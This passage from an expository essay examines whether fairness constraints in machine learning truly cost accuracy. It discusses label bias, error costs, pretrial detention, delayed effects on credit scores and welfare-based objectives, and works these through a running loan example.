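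Cooper and Abrams also borrow the moral concept of "compounding injustice" from Hellman. A decision-maker compounds an injustice by using the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to treat the victim worse. A lender does this if it refuses a woman a loan because of an income that pay discrimination has lowered.

Her low income is the kind of correctly recorded injustice that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, so correcting the labels would change nothing. Hellman's idea can therefore be a reason to accept a loss of accuracy, but the loss is still real. Anyone who accepts that reason must still weigh it against the lender's losses and the harm of default to the borrower.

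### Correct labels and unequal features

A trade-off can also arise when every label is correct but the features are less informative about one group. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) introduced the term "construct space" for the characteristics a decision-maker would like to know, such as intelligence. Its term "observed space" covers what the decision-maker can measure, such as a score on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The measurement may be noisier or more distorted for one group than for another.

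Nobody can observe the construct space, so conclusions about it rest on an assumption. The assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get" is that the measurements represent people faithfully. Their alternative, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space and any observed difference between them is a distortion. The same measurements are compatible with both assumptions, so they cannot show which is right.

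Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, use this framework to explain where the trade-off comes from. They measure how well the features separate people with favourable labels from people with unfavourable ones, using a quantity called Chernoff information:

C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) × P₁(x)^u, with the minimum taken over u between 0 and 1

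Within a group, P₀ is the distribution of the features x among people with the unfavourable label, and P₁ is the distribution among people with the favourable one. If the two distributions are identical, C is zero and the features don't help predict the label. As the distributions overlap less, C rises and the best possible classifier makes fewer errors.

Their Theorem 1 compares C across groups. If it is equal, the best classifier for each group already satisfies equal opportunity, so there is no trade-off. If it is lower for the disadvantaged group, the best classifiers miss qualified people at different rates. Equalising those rates then requires a less accurate classifier for at least one group. (The proofs use a standard approximation to the error rates and assume that half of each group has each label.)

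In their example of an exam, unqualified people in the advantaged group average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. The standard deviation is 1 in each case, so C is 2 for the advantaged group and 1.125 for the disadvantaged group. The most accurate pass mark is 2 for the advantaged group, which fails 2.3% of its qualified people, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which fails 6.7%.

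Lowering the second pass mark to 2 makes these rates equal, but it also raises the pass rate of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group from 6.7% to 15.9% and the group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. Dutta and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, so this loss of accuracy is real and is a counterexample to the claim that the trade-off is tautological. Their assumptions are consistent because they assume that the noise is in the features, although Cooper and Abrams cite the paper as one that acknowledges the labels are noisy and then treats them as true.

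Theorem 2 is the basis for the paper's claim that fairness and accuracy can agree. It states that whenever C is lower for the disadvantaged group, there are "ideal" distributions of that group's features for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the exam example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would average 0 instead of 1. A pass mark of 2 would then be the most accurate, with an error rate of 2.3%. Dutta and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data.

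The theorem does not justify that conclusion on its own. Its construction produces ideal distributions for any data with unequal C, whatever the cause, so their existence is not evidence that anyone treated the group unfairly. Dutta and colleagues also note that the ideal distributions are not unique, and they suggest choosing the ones closest to the real data. To interpret these distributions as people's true abilities, they have to assume that perfect measurements would separate people within each group as well as the existing measurements separate people within the advantaged one.

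Scoring the exam against ideal data also leaves the real results unchanged. At a pass mark of 2, 15.9% of the unqualified people in the disadvantaged group still pass, and by the paper's own assumption they really are unqualified. (A third theorem, on gathering more features, describes a way to reduce such errors.)

### When a fairness constraint corrects wrong labels

Researchers can test the effect of label bias by creating it themselves, because they then know both the biased labels and the true ones. Wick and colleagues added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias, which leaves some kinds of people out of the data, to a dataset. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds. When they scored the models on fair labels, fairness and accuracy rose together.

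According to *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines the experiments, one fairness method learned from unlabelled cases as well as labelled ones, and its performance and fairness stayed constant as the bias grew. Wick and colleagues acknowledged that the other fairness methods "all succumb to selection bias". Their results show that a known bias can create a false trade-off, but they cannot show that a real dataset contains such a bias.

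Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes undo the bias completely. They assume that the most accurate rule approves the same share of each group and errs at the same rate η in both, with the errors spread evenly. The groups therefore have equal base rates. Bias then enters the training data for the disadvantaged group in two stages:

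1. Some of the group's cases go missing, at rates that can differ between true positives and true negatives.
2. A share ν of the remaining positives receive a negative label.

Suppose the disadvantaged group is a fifth of the population, the best rule misclassifies 20% of people, and half of the group's truly positive members are labelled negative. Among the people in this group whom the best rule would approve, 80% are truly positive, but only 40% are labelled positive. Because most of them are labelled negative, ordinary training rejects the whole group.

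Now add the requirement that equal opportunity holds on the biased data. A model that rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group must also reject everyone in the advantaged group, which causes many errors because that group is large. The best rule, by contrast, still meets the requirement. The wrong labels fall at random among the group's positives, so the rule approves the same share of those who keep a positive label as it did before. If no cases are missing, training recovers the best rule whenever

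(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.44, so the constraint restores the rule that is most accurate on the true labels. With both kinds of bias present and no more than a quarter of the population in the disadvantaged group, recovery works for any error rate below one third, however many labels are wrong, as long as some positives remain.

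Equalized odds fails under label bias. When the best rule correctly identifies positives in the disadvantaged group that were recorded as negatives, they count as false positives, so the rule appears to violate equalized odds. Giving the group's recorded positives more weight in training corrects either kind of bias alone but can fail when both occur.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) proved that the conditions for equal opportunity to succeed are necessary as well as sufficient. They also found the exact conditions under which demographic parity succeeds. Blum and Stangl had dismissed demographic parity because it failed in an example with missing positives. Sharma and Deshpande extended the equal opportunity result to error rates that vary from person to person within a limit. For arbitrary data, they proved similar results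 for models that can decline to make a prediction, and for model classes whose best model stays the best after small changes to the data.

They also found that recovery can become impossible if the same bias distorts the data repeatedly, as can happen when each dataset feeds into the next. They write that their "simplistic data bias models" cannot truthfully represent historical and social biases, which result from complex interactions over time.

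The assumption of equal base rates is a bigger limitation for many uses. Blum and Stangl accept that it may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it in others by pointing to alleged crimes for which police arrest groups at very different rates, even though the groups commit them at similar rates.

In the loan example the assumption is false, and the method fails. Given the 14 wrong labels, the rule that satisfies equal opportunity with the highest recorded accuracy approves all of B's middle band. But it also refuses about 107 of the 240 middle-band applicants in A, to bring the approval rate among A's repayers down to the 82.0% recorded for B. These refusals reduce true accuracy by more than the approvals in B increase it, so true accuracy falls to 76.2%, from 76.9% without any constraint.

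### An imagined fair world

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, propose changing the data before training and testing to approximate a "fictitious and normatively desired" world. In that world, a protected attribute such as race or sex has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. Groups then have equal base rates by design, so the conflict Kleinberg and colleagues proved between calibration and equal error rates does not arise.

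To approximate this world, they use two existing methods that shift the data of the disadvantaged group. Put simply, if someone in that group earns more than 70% of its members, the methods replace their income with the income at the same position in the other group. The methods also adjust the outcome and every other feature that the protected attribute affects. The developer has to supply a diagram of what causes what, and a mistake in it can leave some of the attribute's effect in the data.

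Leininger and colleagues first ran 25 simulations of credit applications in both worlds. They trained models on real-world data with an increasing penalty for unequal predictions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. As predictions became more equal, the models' AUC fell on real-world test data but rose on data from the fair world.

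They then applied the methods to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Models trained and tested on the adjusted data came close to satisfying four group fairness measures at once. The demographic parity score, where 1 means equal rates, rose from 0.81 to 0.99. AUC was 0.716 on the original data and 0.712 and 0.713 on the two adjusted versions. These AUC figures were measured against different labels, so their closeness does not show that making the models fairer had little effect on real-world accuracy.

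Leininger and colleagues point out that the label in the Wisconsin data is whether the lender granted the loan. A perfect score would mean that the model reproduced lenders' decisions, or an adjusted version of them, but it would not measure how well the model predicted which applicants could repay.

Testing against a fair world, where B has the same base rate as A, is open to a more basic objection even when repayment records are perfect. In the original loan example, 103 of the 200 applicants in B repay, but 134 would in the fair world. The test therefore counts at least 31 real defaulters as repayers, and a lender scores higher for approving them. They would still default, harming their finances and the lender's.

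Leininger and colleagues say that equal base rates can be justified if the differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. But historical discrimination can produce real differences in who repays, and removing those differences from the data makes predictions about real people less accurate. It may still be right to treat applicants as though the discrimination had never happened, but that is a moral judgement, which concern about compounding injustice might support. Reporting agreement with the fair world as accuracy obscures that judgement.

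Choosing the fair world involves further value judgements. Leininger and colleagues removed every effect of the protected attribute, but note that other researchers consider some of these effects legitimate and keep them. A model's measured performance in the fair world therefore depends on which differences researchers consider unjust.

### Choosing what to predict

Even a correct label can lead to unfair decisions if it is a poor proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example from American health care. It examined a commercial risk score that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The score predicted medical spending about equally well for Black and white patients, since those with the same score went on to have similar costs regardless of race.

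At the 97th percentile of risk, above which the hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

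The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which found the same problem in a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Together they replaced the label with one that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%. Better spending records or more accurate predictions of spending would not have achieved this.

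In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that choosing a model's output variable, the quantity it predicts, is as much a value judgement as choosing a fairness measure. An employer wants to know who will be a good employee, but no data on this exist for most applicants, so a developer may train the model to find people who resemble those the company hired before. Developers must also compromise between the relevance and the quantity of their data. A company may have plenty of data on all its past hires but very little on how people performed in the job it wants to fill.

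Cofone lists three conditions for a real trade-off: the fairness measure must not already include accuracy, the output variable must closely track what matters, and that variable must not be biased. Skin cancer detection could meet all three. A biopsy gives a reliable label, and melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin. Requiring the model to diagnose cancer at equal rates across skin tones would therefore cause missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies.

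The conditions on the output variable are sound, but the one on fairness measures is wrong. Cofone argues that equalized odds cannot conflict with accuracy because it is defined by error rates, but error rates can be equal without being low. In the original loan example, with correct labels, the single most accurate rule violates equalized odds, so any rule that satisfies equalized odds makes more mistakes.

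Criminal justice is Cofone's main example of a biased output variable. Risk scores are supposed to help courts judge who will commit another crime, but developers train them on who is arrested again. Some studies Cofone cites estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely as white suspects to be arrested, while others put the difference at between 9% and 22%. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests accurately and still exaggerate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend. Releasing more of them would then lower measured accuracy without necessarily increasing crime. Cofone accepts that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little, depending on the size of the bias.

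In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) used causal inference to test this argument on the COMPAS data. They report that the data contain racial bias and that models such as COMPAS make it worse. They also found that fairness constraints do not necessarily reduce accuracy in predicting reoffending, because the constraints can correct distortions in the arrest data.

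This is evidence against treating the measured loss of accuracy as a loss of public safety. But the COMPAS data record arrests and omit crimes that the police never discovered. Any estimate of how well a model predicts actual reoffending therefore depends on an assumption about how arrests relate to crimes, and a different assumption could change the estimate.

### Evidence of label bias

The same difficulty affects most claims about label bias. Researchers rarely see the true outcomes, and if they did, they would train on them. Inferring bias from one group's worse recorded outcomes assumes that the groups' true outcomes are equal, which is the point in dispute. In the original loan example, B's base rate is 15.5 points lower than A's even though every label is correct.

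Explaining the gap with other recorded facts does not rule out bias either, because two records made by the same institution can agree when they share the same error. Cofone describes a study of a federal probation risk score that was higher, on average, for Black people. The study attributed 66% of the difference to criminal history and concluded that bias was unlikely. Cofone replies that if policing is biased, it affects criminal histories as well as later arrests.

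The most direct evidence comes from an audit of the labels. The lender could check the payments of the 42 middle-band applicants in B whom it recorded as defaulters. Finding eight who actually repaid would be enough to make approving the band the more accurate choice, since the records already show 28 repayers among its 70 applicants. The lender should audit group A in the same way, because errors equally common in both groups would not be label bias.

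Where an audit is impossible, researchers can look for a second measure that does not share the suspected bias. Obermeyer and colleagues compared spending with chronic conditions, and doctors can check a first impression with a biopsy. For crime, researchers can compare arrests with surveys that ask people about their own offences, though people may not answer truthfully. Convictions are a less independent check because courts may be biased too.

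Neither approach shows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. To find out, the lender could approve a random sample of them and see who repays. This would show whether past refusals had left good borrowers out of the records, but some of the new borrowers would default.

If none of this evidence is available, researchers can still calculate how the result depends on the amount of bias. Cooper and Abrams suggest using a prior, a probability distribution over how much unfairness the data contain, to correct the measure of accuracy. They acknowledge that such a model would involve normative assumptions of its own. For the lender, approving B's middle band would raise accuracy only if more than seven of the 42 recorded defaults are wrong. If the plausible estimates range from two to fourteen, the lender does not know whether approving the band would raise or lower its accuracy.

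## Which harms enter the calculation

Correct labels show which decisions were mistakes, but not how much harm each mistake did. A lender that refuses someone who would have repaid loses the interest, and the applicant may lose the chance to buy a car for work. A lender that approves someone who defaults loses the money it lent, and the borrower ends up with a debt and a worse credit record. Anyone who compares two models has to weigh these harms against each other, and a researcher who uses plain accuracy weighs them equally.

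### The weights inside accuracy

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, regardless of the kind of error or whom it harms. In the loan example, the lender refuses 48 people who would have repaid, and its accuracy is 78.3% whether they wanted the money for a holiday or for surgery.

Accuracy also weights each group by its size. In the loan example, overall accuracy is 0.8 times the accuracy for A plus 0.2 times the accuracy for B. Suppose one formula has to serve both groups, and changing it corrects nine decisions in A but introduces eight errors in B. Overall accuracy rises, even though B's error rate rises by 4 percentage points and A's falls by only 1.1.

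Counting each person once is a form of impartiality that many people would defend. Averaging the two groups' accuracy rates instead would make an error about someone in B count four times as much as an error about someone in A. The choice matters only when a model has to compromise between the groups, because if the lender can find the best rule for each group separately, both ways of counting lead to the same rules.

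### Error costs and the cut-off

Let a false denial cost 1 and a false approval cost r. For an applicant who repays with probability p, approval costs r × (1 − p) on average and refusal costs p. Approval is the cheaper decision when r × (1 − p) < p, which rearranges to

p > r / (1 + r)

With r = 1 the cut-off is 50%, the rule that maximises accuracy. Other values of r change whom the lender approves:

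| Cost of a false approval, in false denials (r) | Cut-off | Bands approved | Accuracy | Approval rate in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Below 20% | All | 63.9% | 100% and 100% |
| 0.25 to 1.5 | 20% to 60% | Top two | 78.3% | 80% and 60% |
| 1.5 to 9 | 60% to 90% | High only | 72.1% | 50% and 25% |
| Above 9 | Above 90% | None | 36.1% | 0% and 0% |

The cautious lender's rule of approving only the high band fell below the trade-off curve when the vertical axis showed accuracy, but it is the best rule available if a default costs the lender four times as much as a lost customer. The value of r also changes the gap in approval rates, even without a fairness constraint.

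*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a more general version of the formula, in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. The numerator is the extra cost of approving a defaulter rather than refusing one. The denominator is that amount plus the extra cost of refusing a repayer rather than approving one. If correct decisions have no costs or benefits, the formula reduces to r / (1 + r).

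The formula does not specify whose costs r should include. The hypothetical lender in the study by Hardt and colleagues breaks even on borrowers with an 18% chance of default, which corresponds to an r of about 4.6, but that figure covers only the lender's money. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) consider the harm credit card decisions do to society. They argue that withholding credit from people who deserve it does more than ten times as much harm as granting it to people who cannot repay, because refusals damage the finances of poorer households. Their ratio implies an r below 0.1, which puts the cut-off below 9%. The lender in the loan example would then approve all 1,000 applicants, and 361 would default. Wu and colleagues do not estimate how such defaults would affect the borrowers.

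Their main proposal, for criminal justice, is to minimise a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a tolerance τ of each other:

minimise Σ α × FN(group) × W(group), subject to |FN(group i) − FN(group j)| ≤ τ

Here α is the cost of a false negative and W is the group's share of the population. Wu and colleagues say the method makes the ethical choice of error costs explicit, and they also define a cost β for false positives. But β does not appear in this final objective, and without it α has no effect, because multiplying the whole sum by a constant does not change which model minimises it. A court could reach the minimum by classifying every defendant as a future offender, since no group would then have any false negatives and the gap would be zero. (The formula they print for FN is the usual false positive rate. With that formula, the court would reach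 the minimum by classifying nobody as a future offender.) Adding β to the objective would fix the problem, but someone would have to choose its value, and Wu and colleagues find that balance "inherently vague and tough" in criminal justice.

### Public safety and pretrial detention

Corbett-Davies and colleagues faced the same choice in one of the field's founding papers, on whom courts should detain before trial. They measured a detention rule d by its "immediate utility":

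u(d, c) = E[Y × d(X)] − c × E[d(X)] = E[d(X) × (p − c)]

X is what the court knows about a defendant, and d(X) is 1 if the rule detains that person and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime on release, and p is the probability that Y is 1 given X. The constant c is the number of violent crimes that detaining one person must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. If c is 0.25, preventing one violent crime is worth detaining four people.

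In the second form of the equation, detaining someone adds p − c to the total, so the best rule is for the court to detain everyone whose risk exceeds c, whatever their race. This is the same calculation as the lender's, with c in place of r / (1 + r).

A fairness requirement replaces the single cut-off with one for each group. If the court must detain the same share of each race, it does best by detaining the riskiest people within each, which might mean a cut-off of 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white ones. Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to a cut-off for each group, though at different levels. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove this by considering any other rule that meets the requirement. Such a rule detains some people while releasing riskier ones from the same group. If the court swaps them so that the number of detainees who would have committed no violent crime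 stays the same, it detains more people who would have committed one. A third requirement, equal detention rates among defendants with similar criminal records, leads to cut-offs that depend on both race and record.

They then estimated the size of the loss with data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They trained their own risk model without race and had each rule detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They measured the loss against a single cut-off, and "low risk" describes people whom that cut-off would release.

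| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cut-off detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report these figures under the heading "The cost of public safety", and Cooper and Abrams recognise the paper as one of the few that describe harms on both sides.

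The paper also openly assumes that all violent crimes are equally costly, that detaining anyone has the same cost c, and that only immediate effects count. It uses arrests for violence as a proxy for violent crime, which the authors consider less biased than arrests for minor offences. Setting the detention rate involves a further value judgement. Under the single cut-off, the least risky person detained has a risk of exactly c, so fixing the rate at 30% also fixes c. The 30% came from how COMPAS sorts people, not from an estimate of how detention affects them.

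Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that letting costs vary between people, such as when a defendant is the sole caretaker of her children, would not significantly affect their formal results. Suppose c is 0.25 for most people and 0.35 for sole caretakers. The court should then detain most defendants with a 30% risk but release sole caretakers with the same risk. The best rule still has a cut-off, but it applies to p − c instead of to risk alone. If sole caretakers are more common in one racial group, that group's average cut-off on risk will be higher even without a fairness constraint. Some of the loss the table records from treating groups differently could then be a gain. The size of the correction is unknown because, as the paper says, individual costs are hard to estimate. Judges who estimate them case by case could also introduce their own biases.

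Cooper and Abrams object that the calculation leaves out future effects, including the possibility that detaining someone leads to later arrests. Suppose each detention eventually causes h additional violent crimes, for instance because the person loses a job. Detention is then worthwhile only when p > c + h. If c is 0.25 and h is 0.05, the cut-off rises from 25% to 30%, and the court should release everyone whose risk is between 25% and 30%.

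This would be a reason to detain fewer people of every race, but it would not necessarily reduce the estimated loss from fairness. All the rules in the table detain 30% of defendants, so an h that is the same for everyone adds the same amount to each rule. The comparison changes only if detention harms some people more than others. Equal detention rates put more low-risk people in jail, so if detention harms low-risk people most, since they may have more to lose, equal rates would reduce public safety by more than the table indicates.

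### Harms outside the formula

Some missing harms, such as the effect of a parent's detention on children or the severity of the crime, can be added to the formula once someone estimates them, but others are harder to include.

One harm is the wrong done to a person whom the state jails for a crime they would not have committed. With c at 0.25, three of every four people detained right at the cut-off would not have offended. Under the formula, their detention is justified if it prevents enough crime. Raising c would not satisfy someone who thinks that innocent people have a right not to be used in this way, or that detention based on a statistical prediction is an affront to their dignity. The opposing argument is that releasing dangerous defendants also harms innocent people, and a court that refuses to compare the two groups still decides which of them suffers.

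The formula also omits people who never receive a score, because it averages only over those in the data. Suppose that B's 80 low-band applicants expect refusal and stop applying. The lender approves all 120 remaining applicants in B, so B's approval rate rises from 60% to 100%, above A's 80%. Accuracy barely changes, from 78.3% to 78.2%. Nobody in B has gained a loan, and the 16 who stopped applying but would have repaid no longer count as errors.

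Researchers can model this kind of loss by tracking who stays in the pool. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model by Zhang and colleagues in which the number of customers from a group depends on how many the firm had before, how many it keeps and how many new ones arrive. A firm that serves a group badly can therefore lose that group's customers over time.

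### Effects on later credit scores

Common fairness measures also leave out some harms to the people who do get a decision. Valdrighi and colleagues list the decision-maker's losses separately from the harms to the people it decides about. If every loan refusal harms the applicant equally, requiring the same average harm in each group gives demographic parity. If a refusal harms only people who would have repaid, the same requirement gives a version of equal opportunity. In both cases, an approval counts as harmless to the applicant, even when it ends in default.

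In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) count the harm that default does to the borrower. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. They ask how a lending rule changes a group's average score after one round of loans. A rule causes "active harm" if the average falls, and "relative harm" if the average ends up lower than it would have under a lender that only maximised profit.

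Their simulation used a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. A borrower then gains on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. In the loan example, the expected change is +52.5 points for a high-band borrower, −15 for a middle-band borrower and −105 for a low-band borrower. The average for all 200 applicants in B depends on the rule:

| Applicants approved in B | Approval rate in B | Average change in B's scores |
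|---|---|---|
| High band | 25% | +13.1 |
| Top two bands | 60% | +7.9 |
| Top two bands and 40 from the low band | 80% | −13.1 |

Demographic parity therefore turns an average gain into an average loss for the group it is meant to help. As the approval rate rises, the average change climbs to a peak and then falls, eventually below zero. Liu and colleagues call the graph of this relationship the outcome curve. In B, the average change becomes negative once the lender approves more than 67.5% of applicants.

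Their theorems describe when a fairness constraint lowers a group's average score. If the lender has a stricter break-even point than the borrowers, as banks usually do, maximising profit never lowers it. Demographic parity can, particularly when the disadvantaged group is small, because the cheapest way for the lender to comply is then to raise that group's approval rate towards the majority's. Equal opportunity can also lower the average score, and neither constraint is safer in every case. Equal opportunity can even lead the lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without any constraint.

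Liu and colleagues tested the model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, restricted to Black and white consumers. When the bank lost ten times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, neither constraint caused active harm. When it lost four times as much, demographic parity made the bank lend to so many Black applicants that their average score fell. In the loan example, the effect at a ratio of four is milder, because the lender would reach parity by approving 50 of B's middle-band applicants, which would reduce B's average gain from 13.1 points to 9.4.

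These results depend on the assumption that refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. If refusal lowered scores by more than 15 points, middle-band applicants would on average be better off with a loan. For low-band applicants, the drop would have to exceed 105 points. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can lower a real score slightly, but by much less than a default. They also show that if the bank underestimates a group's scores, fairness constraints are less likely to cause harm, because the bank would otherwise lend to too few of the group's members.

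The measure of harm is also open to dispute. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing fairness constraints with a rule that maximises the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the loan example, that rule would refuse B's entire middle band, including 42 people who would have repaid. Applicants in that band would have safer scores but not the money they asked for, and a loan may be worth some risk to a person's credit record. A rule that protects applicants from loans they want needs a justification beyond the average score.

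*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a training method that searches for the most accurate model within limits on how its decisions later affect people. The developer supplies the measure of those effects, so someone still has to choose it and obtain data on it.

Valdrighi and colleagues used the same kind of credit data to ask whether a fairer rule could be better for the lender too. "Fairer" meant a lower refusal rate for the group refused more often, which never requires treating the other group more strictly. They varied the weight on fairness, applied each rule once, updated everyone's score, and then applied the same rule to the changed population. A refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points and a default lowered it by 150.

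When the gain from repayment was 75 points, any fairness weight below about 0.19 was a bad choice for both sides, because a larger weight would have reduced the lender's loss in the second round without raising the refusal rate of the worse-off group. This would have meant lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from a score of about 655 to about 580. With gains of 37.5 and 150 points, the weights below which this happened were 0.09 and 0.27. The lender benefits because people just below its break-even point who repay come back as better customers, while those who default cause it no loss in the second round because it can refuse them.

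However, the borrowers who default still have lower scores, which this comparison ignores because it measures applicants' interests only by refusals. It also leaves out the lender's losses in the first round. These are negligible for a small change in the cut-off, since applicants at the break-even point cost the lender nothing on average, but they may not be for a change as large as 75 points.

The two papers are compatible. If a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying, but approval raises applicants' credit scores on average as long as that chance is above 67%. A fairness constraint that lowers the cut-off can therefore raise or lower the scores of the people it adds, depending on how far the cut-off moves.

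When Valdrighi and colleagues instead required equal refusal rates, the lender complied partly by raising the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700. Its losses on this larger group outweighed the gains, and it did best in the second round when it ignored fairness.

Their most troubling finding is that lending can harm borrowers and also make the lender more accurate. In an extreme version of the model, repayment did not raise scores and default lowered them by 150 points. As the weight on fairness increased, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying fell, but the lender's accuracy in the second round improved. The loan example shows why. The lender is wrong about 40% of middle-band applicants and 20% of low-band ones, so a default that moves someone from the middle band to the low band leaves that person worse off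 but easier to classify.

All these results come from simulations that assume how borrowers' scores change, not from data on real borrowers after a lender adopted a fairness constraint. They show that such a constraint can harm the group it is meant to help, but not how often this happens.

### Whose objective the model serves

Economists' standard way to expose the value judgements in a decision rule is to ask what weights on different people's welfare would make that rule the best one. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018), an early paper applying this method to machine learning, works back from a classifier's decisions to the weights that would justify them. It treats fairness as a social good in its own right, not only as something that reduces accuracy.

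In the loan example, the parity rule approves 40 low-band applicants in B, of whom 8 repay and 32 default. This is the best rule only if, in B, a loan to a repayer is worth exactly four times as much as avoiding a default. For A, any ratio from two-thirds to four would justify the lender's decisions. A lender that adopts parity may never have considered these ratios, but others could ask it to defend them.

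Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, use this approach and find that tightening a constraint that requires equality between groups can make both groups worse off. Always preferring the "more fair" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, under which a change that makes everyone worse off is not an improvement. In the loan example, a milder case, parity closes the gap in approval rates but leaves A's average credit score unchanged and lowers B's. The finding is a strong objection to fairness measures whose only purpose is to benefit a disadvantaged group. It has less force against someone who values equal treatment for its own sake, or who thinks the welfare measure leaves out something important.

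Kasy and Abebe question the decision-maker's objective. As *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises their argument, an algorithm can treat people of equal "merit" fairly and still reinforce existing inequality, because merit means whatever serves the decision-maker's objective. For example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve only the 536 people in A and the 103 in B who will repay. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy equalized odds. But if repayment adds 75 points to a credit score, the average would rise by about 50 points in A and 39 in B, widening the gap between the groups.

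Kasy and Abebe propose asking how an algorithm affects inequality and who has the power to choose its objective. These questions cover injustices that error rates don't measure, such as low wages that leave some people unable to repay. That does not mean the lender should approve more people who will default, which would hurt those borrowers under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues. Smaller loans, lower interest or higher wages might help more, but a model that can only approve or refuse cannot offer them. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* considers a decision-maker whose goal is to reduce inequality, a goal that a public agency might adopt more readily than a bank.

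Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, also want to change the objective, and they explain why a constraint may not be enough. Suppose a college wants to admit as many members of one group as possible, whatever their ability. Ability has the same average in both groups but varies less in the favoured one. A regulator requires the college to treat equally able people from the two groups alike. The college can comply and still favour its preferred group by admitting only applicants of middling ability, who are more likely to belong to that group. It then rejects the best applicants from both groups.

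Their alternative begins with "essential features", facts that would be a legitimate basis for the decision even if they differed greatly between groups. They define an objective as fair if a decision-maker who knew these features could not achieve it better by also knowing the protected attribute. For example, an employer that wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers has a reason to guess which applicants will take parental leave, since they will work fewer hours. The employer no longer has that reason if it
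 compares the hours of people who take leave with what is normal for others who take leave, and the hours of people who don't with what is normal for others who don't.

Jørgensen and colleagues tried this on simulated admissions, where a university picks half of 100,000 applicants and wants as many as possible to graduate. With the test score as the essential feature, they adjusted the objective so that the university admitted 13,114 minority students instead of 11,057. The number of minority graduates rose by 394, and the total number of graduates fell by 97, to 25,573.

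In one experiment on the COMPAS data, a penalty for high predicted risk among African-American defendants lowered their average prediction from 0.56 to 0.44, close to the 0.43 for white defendants. The mean squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for a model that gives everyone the same prediction. The penalty subtracts about 13 percentage points from the best estimate for each African-American defendant, stopping at zero. The adjusted number is therefore no longer the probability of a new offence, and a judge who read it as one would be misled.

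The choice of essential features determines these results. For COMPAS, the only essential feature Jørgensen and colleagues chose was whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. Including prior offences would have left in place any difference in risk that those offences explain. In the admissions example, they decided against using graduation as the essential feature because in some circumstances it would justify a higher test-score requirement for minority applicants. They say that human intuition is "the ultimate arbiter" of such choices. Their method makes the value judgement easier to find and discuss, but someone who disagrees about which features are essential will also disagree about the result.

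### Whether medicine should favour accuracy

Cooper and Abrams report that several computer scientists make an exception for health care, arguing that models there should favour accuracy because putting fairness first could have "devastating" consequences, such as more missed cancers. This concern is reasonable, but it does not support favouring accuracy.

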